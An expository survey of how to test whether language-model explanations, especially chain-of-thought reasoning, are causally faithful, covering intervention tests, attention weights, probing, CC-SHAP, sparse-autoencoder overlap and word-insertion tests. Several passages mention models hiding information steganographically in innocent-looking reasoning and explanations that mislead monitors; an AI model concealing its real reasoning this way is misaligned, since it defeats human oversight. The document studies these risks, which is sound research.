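# Causal faithfulness as a criterion for evaluating explanations of language models

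## What it means for an explanation to be causally faithful

An explanation of a language model's answer is causally faithful if the factors it cites as reasons made a difference to the answer. A model asked why it gave an answer will nearly always produce a reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. We can test an explanation by changing a factor it cites and checking whether the answer changes too.

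Researchers often take such explanations at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought ("CoT", the reasoning a model writes before its answer) treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

### One question and its explanations

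Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, print a multiple-choice question that is small enough to think with: "Which is the best example of an object that refracts light?" The options are eyeglasses, mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. A model from Meta's Llama 3 family picks eyeglasses, and its reasoning comes to this:

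1. Refract means to bend light.
2. Which object bends light?
3. Eyeglasses do.

These steps are a chain of thought. An explanation of the same answer could also be a highlight, which marks the input words that supposedly influenced the answer, perhaps "refracts" and "light", or a free-text reason, a sentence such as "because their lenses bend light", which a model may well write after it has answered. If the user doesn't let the model write any reasoning first, the model gives a direct answer.

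### Convincing, correct, faithful

The three steps look fine to anyone who remembers school physics, which makes them plausible. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what went on in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both terms from earlier work, but they made the distinction explicit and complained that researchers kept conflating the two, often without stating which one they were measuring. To show the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

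Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users perform better at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they perform better, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

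Some evidence supports distinguishing how well a reasoning step appears to support an answer from how much it influences the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had 15 volunteers rate how well each of 100 reasoning steps supported a model's answer. They estimated each step's influence by training the model to unlearn the step's content and measuring how far the probability of its original answer fell. The correlation between the ratings and estimated influence was 0.15, rising to 0.27 when they excluded steps whose removal made the original answer more likely. The influence estimates have problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results don't suggest that readers can identify the influential steps by reading them.

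Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose the model had answered "mirrors" and written that to refract means to bounce light back. Both the definition and the answer are wrong, but if the definition led the model to answer "mirrors", the explanation is faithful and would help someone find the source of the error. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that score explanations against answers people have marked as right. The eyeglasses steps are true and end in the right answer, but neither fact shows that the steps helped cause the model to give that answer.

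### A causal vocabulary

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from the weights and the input text, so they change with each input.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, with the rest left alone, to see what follows. Swapping "refracts" for "reflects" in the eyeglasses question is an intervention. The altered question is a counterfactual input, a copy of the input in which one feature differs. It lets an experimenter test a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise: had the question asked about reflecting light, the model would have picked mirrors. The causal effect of the swap is the difference it makes to the outcome. Over many questions, experimenters report an average effect, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues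 (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, write as

E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

Here Y is the outcome (such as whether the answer is right), E is the average, and do(X) means the experimenter set X directly instead of waiting for it to occur.

Setting a variable by hand helps show whether it causes an outcome or only shares a common cause with it. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings rain, so the needle predicts rain well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. A mediator carries a cause's influence to its effect, as the current does between a light switch and a lamp. Cutting the wire stops the current, so the switch no longer affects the lamp.

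A factor is necessary for an answer if the answer would have been different without it, and sufficient if its presence is enough to produce the answer. The eyeglasses steps could easily be sufficient without being necessary. Anyone who reads them will answer "eyeglasses", but a model might reach that answer from the question alone. Deleting the steps would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had been using them, because it would still get the answer from the question. A deletion test can therefore miss a real cause.

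### Three ways to connect question, reasoning and answer

Bao and colleagues treat the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer as three variables and ask which of them influence which.

In a causal chain, prompt → reasoning → answer, the reasoning is a mediator, so the prompt affects the answer only through the written steps. Rewriting steps that argue for eyeglasses so that they argue for mirrors changes the answer to "mirrors". Changing the question while keeping the steps does not change the answer. The reasoning is then itself a faithful explanation, provided that its words affect the model through their ordinary meaning.

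The prompt can also cause both the answer and the reasoning, without the reasoning affecting the answer. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023), call reasoning post-hoc when the conclusion was already certain before the model produced the reasoning. The explanation then comes after the conclusion in the causal order, even if it appears first on the page. To be faithful, it has to describe what happened inside the model between question and answer. The three steps might do that if the internal computation also included the bending of light as an intermediate step, but editing the steps can't show whether it did.

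Both routes can also operate at once, so that the prompt affects the answer partly through the steps and partly around them. A language model's design permits this by default, because the model produces each new piece of text from all the text before it, which still includes the question when the model gives its answer. A fully faithful explanation would have to cover both what the steps contributed and what bypassed them. If the user had added "I think it's A" to the eyeglasses question and that remark had nudged the answer, the three steps would explain only part of why the model gave it.

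Bao and colleagues tested for these structures by changing either the reasoning or the prompt while holding the other fixed. They replaced the reasoning with correct steps or with steps containing altered numbers. In the prompt, they reworded the instructions or added a remark suggesting a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 showed the chain structure on school-level word problems. Altered numbers cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and correct steps raised it to 100%, while changes to the prompt made almost no difference. On long additions, the same model's answers depended more on the prompt than on the reasoning. Altered steps lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but a wrong suggestion in the prompt, with the steps unchanged, lowered it to 22.8%.

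Across 24 pairings of a model with a task, Bao and colleagues found both routes in ten, the common cause in five and the chain in four. In the remaining five, neither the prompt nor the reasoning had a significant effect. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, so the counts can't be applied to current systems. The categories are also less distinct than they look in the diagrams. A missing arrow means only that an effect was not statistically significant, and the researchers themselves think every model mixes reasoning with after-the-fact explaining.

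### Naming the right factors, and depending on the text

An explanation can be called faithful in two senses, which *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation correctly names the factors that moved the answer. What the paper calls "causal" faithfulness means that the answer changes when someone changes the reasoning written before it. That name is unfortunate, because experimenters need interventions to test either property. "Dependence on the reasoning" is clearer and leaves "causal faithfulness" free as the broader term.

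An explanation can have explanatory faithfulness even if the answer didn't depend on it, and the reverse is also possible. Siegel and colleagues report an example of the first case from Llama 2 70B. The model was told that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to judge whether this supported, contradicted or left open the statement that the horses were scrawny. It gave "left open" a probability of 75%. When the experimenters inserted one word to describe the horses as "joyous", the probability of "contradicted" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%. The model's explanation was that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This reasoning is poor, but it names the word that changed the answer, and the answer can't have depended on the explanation because the model wrote the explanation second.

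The same kind of experiment can also show that an explanation left out something that affected the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave Qwen2.5-72B a scene in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building. The model assigned 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", the model assigned 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour. A human reader would not have guessed that the colour mattered, so finding the omission required the intervention.

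In multiplication experiments by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on the written steps. Accuracy was 45.4% with the model's own steps, 63.8% with correct ones and zero with corrupted ones. Yet when the experimenters kept the correct steps and added a remark suggesting a wrong product, accuracy dropped from 64.2% to 48.8%, even though the steps didn't mention the remark. The experimenters supplied those steps, so this isn't a case of a model leaving something out of its own account. But it shows that an answer can depend strongly on a text that omits something else that influenced the answer.

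Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, stronger models can solve more problems without writing anything down, so for many tasks it may be hard to ensure that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Second, a model might come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift or because training rewards hiding information in innocent-looking text (steganography). The answer would then depend on the written reasoning, but that reasoning would still mislead a human reader.

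### Must the answer come from the written steps?

Much current work nevertheless defines faithful reasoning as the strict chain. *CASE* (2026) does so outright, though it adds that generating answers from the reasoning alone is difficult to achieve in natural language, and its training method only pushes models in that direction. *FACT-E* (2026) models the chain of thought as a mediator that transmits the question's influence to the answer. The fullest version comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set three conditions:

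- The reasoning is sufficient if H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so this means that someone who has read the reasoning has little doubt about the answer.
- The reasoning is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, and the condition means that the prompt gives hardly any further clue to the answer once one has the reasoning.
- The reasoning is necessary if the answer changes when an experimenter disturbs the reasoning.

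They require all three, because reasoning can be necessary and still leave out prompt information that matters, as with the suggested product above.

In the LessWrong essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the strict chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't necessary because the written steps may be an accurate transcript of earlier internal reasoning that also determines the answer directly. One would expect this on easy questions, and the eyeglasses question is presumably easy for any recent model. The chain isn't sufficient because the steps could openly give B as the reason for answer A while encoding a hidden message that the reason is C.

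The essay also questions whether the chain is desirable. Suppose an experimenter asks you which language is most common in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back for the last word and say "French." That answer is true but unfaithful by the strict test. A model that reads a corrupted definition of "refract" and still picks eyeglasses is in the same position.

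The first half of this objection seems right to me only if "faithfulness" means explanatory faithfulness, which is surely what most people want from an explanation.

The essay shows that a written explanation can be accurate without influencing the answer, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is accurate. Establishing that requires examining or altering what happens inside the model, because reading the text isn't enough. The hidden-message case is possible in principle, but the essay gives no observed example and predicts the behaviour only where training discourages revealing the real reasoning.

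The chain does help with oversight, which is what Jia and colleagues want it for. If every influence on the answer has to pass through the text, a person or program monitoring the text has at least a chance of catching it. That is a good reason to train models towards the chain, but a weaker reason to call every departure from it unfaithful.

One of Jia and colleagues' own results fits this view, though not decisively. They took hard science questions on which a planted hint had changed the model's answer, and had four other models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. But when they blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less, so it seemed to depend less on its reasoning even though it acknowledged the hint more often. The researchers attributed this to a bias in the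 measure, and a different, gradient-based measure of dependence ranked the models as they expected.

A related dispute is whether omissions make an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which leaves out a planted hint may be merely incomplete, since a short text has to compress a computation spread over the whole network. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other metrics. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that an explanation is an approximation and so must lose something, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. A graded measure helps if it takes into account how much the omitted factor affected the answer. Leaving out "greyish", which reversed the answer, is harder to excuse as compression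 than leaving out a word that shifted a probability by one point.

### Where to intervene

In the eyeglasses example there are four places to make a change:

- **The input.** Replace "refracts" with "reflects". If bending light was the reason for the answer, the model should now prefer mirrors.
- **The written reasoning.** Keep the question, rewrite step 1 so that refracting means bouncing light back, and let the model answer from there.
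- **The activations.** Run the model on both versions of the question and copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching.
- **The weights.** Train the model further until it is unlikely to produce step 3, which is a form of unlearning, then ask for a direct answer and see whether it is still "eyeglasses".

Experiments that change the text measure contextual faithfulness, and those that change the model's weights measure parametric faithfulness. The experimenter must always decide what counts as a different answer, which is easy when there are four lettered options. In free text, "eyeglasses" and "a pair of spectacles" differ only in wording, so answers must be compared by meaning, using a measure such as semantic entropy.

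## Why a match between explanation and answer does not show a cause

An explanation can fit a model's answer even if the stated reason had no effect on that answer. Suppose a model writes that eyeglasses bend light and then picks eyeglasses, and its reasoning fits its answers in the same way on thousands of other questions. The reasoning would look like the source of the answers, but the fit alone would not show that it was. Evaluators may still check only the fit, because interventions take more work.

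The question may produce the explanation and the answer separately, or the explanation may justify an answer the model had already reached. The stated reason may also be correlated with the real one in the data, as experience is with certain phrases on a CV. A model's activations can contain relevant information that no later computation uses.

### A hiring model that seems to value experience

Suppose a model sorts 100 CVs. Fifty contain a certain keyword, and the model accepts exactly those fifty. Experienced candidates tend to use the keyword, so the pile looks like this:

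| | Experienced | Not experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword (all accepted) | 45 | 5 |
| No keyword (all rejected) | 5 | 45 |

An auditor who looks only at experience will find that the model accepted 90% of the experienced candidates and 10% of the rest. Experience therefore matches the decision in 90 of 100 cases, so an explanation based on experience looks well supported.

Editing the CVs shows that the model's decisions depend on the keyword and not on experience. Adding experience to all 100 CVs, or deleting it from all of them, doesn't change which fifty the model accepts as long as the keyword is left alone. Adding the keyword to every CV makes the model accept all of them, and deleting it from every CV makes the model accept none.

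An auditor who had recorded the keyword could detect this from the ten odd CVs, since five inexperienced candidates got in with it and five experienced ones failed without it. But the auditor has to think of recording it, and nobody would have thought to record whether a building was "greyish", the word that reversed a model's answer in the experiment by Siegel and colleagues. And if every experienced candidate had used the keyword and no one else had, the auditor could never separate the effects of the two, even with more CVs of the same kind.

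### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers had a version of this argument about attention weights. In many text classifiers of the time, an attention layer gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of its word representations. Colouring the words by weight produces a highlight, which people often read as showing which words were responsible for the output.

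Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the word's representation. Leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For their main type of model, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, average agreement between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across tasks. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. The leave-one-out figures matter most for causal faithfulness because deleting a word is an intervention.

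Jain and Wallace looked for attention weights that differed from the model's own but gave the same prediction. One negative film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model's weights emphasized "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the model's score at 0.01, still firmly negative. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so neither highlight explains the prediction.

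*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each review, so no actual model produced them. Also, a classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number will reach that number under many weightings, so finding a second explanation doesn't rule out the first.

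Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to give the usual predictions with unusual attention. These adversarial weights were less extreme than the hand-set ones. The researchers tested the weights by using them to guide a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On a medical task about types of anaemia, though, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

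They were right that finding alternative weights sufficient for the same prediction doesn't show that the original weights had no effect. But their guidance test is itself correlational. It shows that the weights carry information about which words tend to matter, not that a highlighted word changed a particular answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which reviews the dispute, describes a method for training models to put little attention on chosen words while still demonstrably relying on them. A highlight from such a model would miss the words that caused the answer, but deleting those words would reveal their effect.

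These results all come from small classifiers with a single attention layer. Current language models have many, so the numbers don't apply to them, but it is just as easy to mistake an attention weight for a cause.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in hidden words, uses the properties that probes find in its activations.

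Their method removes the property and measures how word prediction changes. They train a linear probe, find the directions it relies on, and remove those directions from the activations. Then they train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no probe beats guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

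| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removing a property hurt performance, though six is very few for a correlation.

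Even here, "unused" may be too strong. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use that information slightly.

The removal can also take out too much or too little. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found in GPT-2 that probe accuracy is a poor guide to importance, but warned that removing the parts of the model that carry one property may remove other information too. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), removing even information about the correct answer left performance mostly unaffected, which suggests that the model held further copies that the procedure had missed. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*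 (2025), random removal affected the main task more than the original method did in two of three cases, a problem that two more precise methods avoided. So a model does not necessarily use every property that a probe can detect, but a claim that it does not use a particular property depends on how well the removal worked.

### CC-SHAP and self-consistency

Attention and probing concern what goes on inside a model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises a similar worry about explanations in words. Its measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation.

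It starts from Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input tokens (words or pieces of words). The method hides various subsets of the input and records how much the probability of the output changes when token j joins the visible ones. The Shapley value φⱼ is a weighted average of those changes. Dividing by the total gives each token's share,

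rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

which is negative for a token that pushes against the output. An explanation has many output tokens, so the method computes the shares for each and averages them. That gives two profiles over the same input, C(P) for the prediction and C(E) for the explanation, and

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

where DIV is the cosine distance. The score is 1 if the profiles have the same proportions and −1 if they are opposed. If "refracts" does most of the work both in choosing "eyeglasses" and in writing the sentence about bending light, the score will be high.

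Parcalabescu and Frank argue that their score and the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation might come from different parts of the network and still agree. Results also vary widely between tests. On one dataset, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests where an unchanged answer counts as a pass and 0% on three where a changed answer does, because the edits hardly ever affected its answers.

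The argument is slightly too strong. If inserting a word into the input flips the answer, the word is a cause of the answer, and we can learn this without examining the model's internals. Editing the CVs identified the keyword in this way. But such a test doesn't show how the word led to the answer, or whether the explanation describes that process.

The charge applies better to CC-SHAP itself, which compares what caused the answer with what caused the explanation but doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account. Suppose the hiring model writes "accepted for strong experience" whenever the keyword is present. The keyword then causes both the decision and the explanation, so the two profiles match and the score is high, even though the explanation is false. A low score isn't conclusive either, because an explanation that discusses the rejected options has to draw on words that may have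 had little effect on the answer.

### Overlapping features inside the model

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compares the answer and the reasoning inside the model. It measures overlap and causal effect on the same questions, so its results show how well overlap indicates causal effect.

They used sparse autoencoders. A single number in a model's activations usually has no clear meaning, because the model mixes many concepts across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo some of that mixing. It turns the activation vector r into a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds r from the list:

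a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc)

r̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is the function that produces the final entries of the list. Each entry is a feature. For Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the study, r has 2,304 numbers and the list has about 16,000 entries, with roughly a hundred active at once. Because r has to be rebuilt from so few features, each one is more likely to have a single recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues treat features as concepts.

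They ran each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the model's own chain of thought before the answer. In both runs they took the activations at the point where the model gives its answer and put them through the same autoencoder. They kept questions on which the two answers agreed. Three metrics then measure the overlap:

- CC-SAE is the cosine similarity of the two lists of feature strengths, (a_pred · a_cot) / (‖a_pred‖ ‖a_cot‖), where "pred" marks the direct run and "cot" the run with reasoning.
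- Jaccard similarity is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If one run activates features 1 to 4 and the other 3 to 6, it is 2/6.
- Recall takes the features active in the direct run and divides their total strength in the reasoning run by their total strength in the direct run.

The causal metric, Δp, removes the shared features from the direct run and records how far the probability of the original answer ŷ falls:

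r′ = r − W_dec[a ⊙ m]

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

The mask m is 1 for shared features and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the probability of "eyeglasses" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), LogiQA (logic), and OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy (school science). Overlap was generally high but only weakly related to the size of the effect. On LogiQA, Llama had a CC-SAE of 0.91 and an average Δp of 0.145, while Qwen3-1.7B had a lower CC-SAE of 0.83 and a much larger average Δp of 0.51. That comparison is rough because the two models have different autoencoders, but the relationship was also weak within each model, where rank correlations between overlap and Δp across questions mostly lay between 0 and 0.2.

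Wang and colleagues also split the questions at the median of each measure. Of the questions with above-median overlap (CC-SAE), only 54% had an above-median causal effect (Δp), compared with about 50% expected by chance. The ratio of these percentages, called the lift, is 1.08. It ranged from 0.94 to 1.18 across the twenty model-dataset pairs. The median split is crude where nearly every effect is close to the maximum (Qwen3-8B's median Δp on ARC-Easy rounds to 1.00), but the low rank correlations don't depend on the split.

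To check that the shared features were special, the researchers removed other sets of features from the direct run. These are the average drops on ARC-Easy for the strongest case and one of the weakest:

| Features removed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by both runs | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Random, active in only one run | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random, active only in the direct run | 0.18 | 0.20 |
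| Only in the direct run, matched for size of change | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The strongest, in equal number | 0.94 | 0.37 |

In another check, removing extra direct-run features along with the shared ones changed the result by at most 0.12. Removing the shared features had about as large an effect in the run with reasoning as in the direct run.

The size of the effect also depended on the layer where they intervened, and usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers. In the Qwen3 models it stayed high through most of the network, whereas in Llama it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wider or sparser autoencoders gave similar results.

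### What removing the features leaves uncertain

Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero, but for Llama on ARC-Easy, removing unshared features had more than half the effect of removing shared ones. The control sets also can't always match the shared set in size. On LogiQA, Llama's direct run had an average of 13.4 shared features and only 4.2 others to draw from. Features that are active only in the run with reasoning are already at zero in the direct run, so removing them there should do nothing, yet the average drop reached 0.096 in one case. Small values of Δp, such as Llama's 0.037 on GSM8K, could therefore come from the procedure.

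Some of the shared features are also generic. Those shared on more than 90% of a dataset's questions probably reflect the multiple-choice format more than any question's content. Leaving them in place did not change the effect for the Qwen3 models, but for Llama on LogiQA only 30% of the effect remained. A separate check suggested that features for the bare answer letters A to D contributed almost nothing.

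They also tested sufficiency by wiping the activations and restoring only the shared features. On average, this fully restored the original answer's probability, while restoring the same number of random features from the direct run recovered 45% of it. For Llama, the random features recovered more than 90%, but most of Llama's direct-run features were shared, so a random draw would consist largely of the same features.

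A low Δp is also ambiguous, because the model may have a second pathway that produces the answer when the first is removed, or the autoencoder may have missed the important concept.

The larger problem is that a high Δp does not show that the written steps affected the answer. Both runs read the same question. A feature for bending light may be active in both because "refracts" is in both prompts, and removing it from the direct run may well make "eyeglasses" less likely. That would show that the feature is a cause of the direct answer, but the question could still be driving the reasoning and the answer separately. A high Δp also does not show that the text names the feature, and Wang and colleagues found influential shared features that the reasoning never mentioned. They describe what they measure as "causal cross-path feature reuse", which is accurate and narrower than faithfulness.

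### Consistent reasoning with and without a causal link

With a large language model, nobody knows for certain which route an answer took. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on sums with one intermediate step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around at 97 and −1 becomes 96. The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning, and the last number is the answer.

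Under the consistency-based definition, reasoning is faithful if the step and the answer are both what the arithmetic requires. This conflates faithfulness with correctness. Under the intervention-based definition, faithfulness depends on what happens to the answer when someone replaces the 18 with, say, 50. A model that reasons stepwise computes 50 − 19 and answers 31, while a model that skips the step works from the prompt and still answers 96.

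If all the training examples are correct, both kinds of model fit them perfectly and write identical chains, so we can distinguish the models with the edit but not by checking consistency. In practice, models trained on such data did learn to reason stepwise. The researchers suggest that subtracting two numbers is simpler to learn than redoing the whole sum. In support of this, they found that models kept reasoning stepwise for longer when the prompts were harder.

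The researchers then corrupted some of the training data. When the intermediate number was rarely wrong, the models kept using it. Once its error rate passed a threshold, which depended on how noisy the prompts were, they increasingly ignored it. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, one model began by using the intermediate number, then became unsure whenever it conflicted with the prompt, and finally ignored it, so the model's written reasoning became less faithful with more training.

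At that middle stage, replacing 18 with 50 makes the model spread its guesses over all the numbers, so its answer will probably change, but not to 31. An intervention test that records only whether the answer changed would count this as following the reasoning. A better test would check whether the new answer is the one the edited step implies.

These are three-layer networks doing modular arithmetic, so the noise thresholds are not evidence about commercial language models. But the finding that two models can have the same chains and different causes for their answers still applies.

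### What correlations are still good for

Correlational measures would be most useful as a quick first screen, but some of them are slow. CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example, against about 15 seconds for Δp (on different hardware and models). *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score better on faithfulness metrics but excluded CC-SHAP as a training target because it takes too much compute. Feature overlap is quicker to compute, since it needs no removal step, but a lift of 1.08 makes it nearly useless for identifying the questions where the shared features matter.

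A mismatch is more informative than a match. Wang and colleagues print a chain of thought in which Gemma-2-2B answers a question about which soil a plant grows best in. The model writes that the height of the plants and the other three options are all unrelated to the type of soil, then chooses the height of the plants. This reasoning clearly doesn't support the answer, and a program could easily flag many such cases. Similarly, if a probe does no better than guessing, that gives some reason to think the property isn't there for the model to use, as long as the probe is good enough to have found it.

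Correlations can also narrow down what to change. The hiring auditor can't edit every phrase on 100 CVs, but can see from the records that experience matches the decision 90 times and the keyword matches it 100 times. The auditor can then test those two, and editing a handful of CVs is enough to find out which one affects the decision.

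## Tests that change the input

An experimenter can test a model's explanation by changing one feature of the input, such as a detail in a CV given to a hiring model. The experimenter then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the feature, the explanation has left out a cause. If the answer stays the same and the explanation cites the feature, it may be citing something that had no effect.

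These tests use only a model's input and output text, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose weights are secret. They measure explanatory faithfulness, so the model can write its explanation before or after its answer.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the word-insertion test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). A program inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and the model answers and explains again. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't contain the inserted word, the explanation fails. The explanation about the "joyous" horses passes, and the one about the building fails because it leaves out "greyish".

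A failure is informative because the inserted word is the only thing that changed. A pass means much less. Siegel and colleagues pointed out that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since the inserted word would always be in it. Imagine 100 insertions, ten of which change the answer:

| Explanations | Mention the word when it changed the answer | Mention it when it didn't | Yes-or-no score | Correlation |
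| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Copy most of the question | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 90% | 0 |
| Copy all of it | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | undefined |

The yes-or-no score uses only the ten insertions that changed the answer, so it puts the least informative explanations on top. The last column correlates whether the answer changed with whether the explanation mentioned the word, over all 100 insertions. Copying most of the question gives a correlation of zero, because the mentions carry no information about which words mattered. (Copying all of it leaves nothing to correlate, because the mentions never vary.)

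The yes-or-no test also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x, and the result lies between 0 (no probability moved) and 1 (all of it moved). Inserting "joyous" gave a TVD of about 0.7. The graded test, called the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures the correlation across many insertions between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

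The two versions of the test can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered five-option common-sense questions and then explained its answers, it failed the yes-or-no test 24% of the time, its lowest failure rate across three tasks, but its graded score was 0.08, its worst. Its explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they contained the inserted word whether or not it had affected the answer. On sentence pairs like the one about the horses, the model failed slightly more often (29%) but had a graded score of 0.41.

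Both versions check only whether the explanation contains the word or another form of it, not how the explanation uses it. A synonym therefore counts as an omission, and a nonsensical argument passes if it contains the right adjective.

### Long explanations and larger models

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They also tried the simpler correlation from the table above, which they call phi-CCT. It doesn't require answer probabilities, which many companies don't release, and it accounted for 92% of the variance in the graded score, compared with 9% for the original yes-or-no score.

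They then told the models how long their explanations should be, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Concise explanations got higher correlations, largely because inserting random words rarely changes an answer. On a task that asks which of two sentences defies common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's top answer. A model that mentions many words will therefore mostly mention ones that had little influence, which lowers the correlation sharply.

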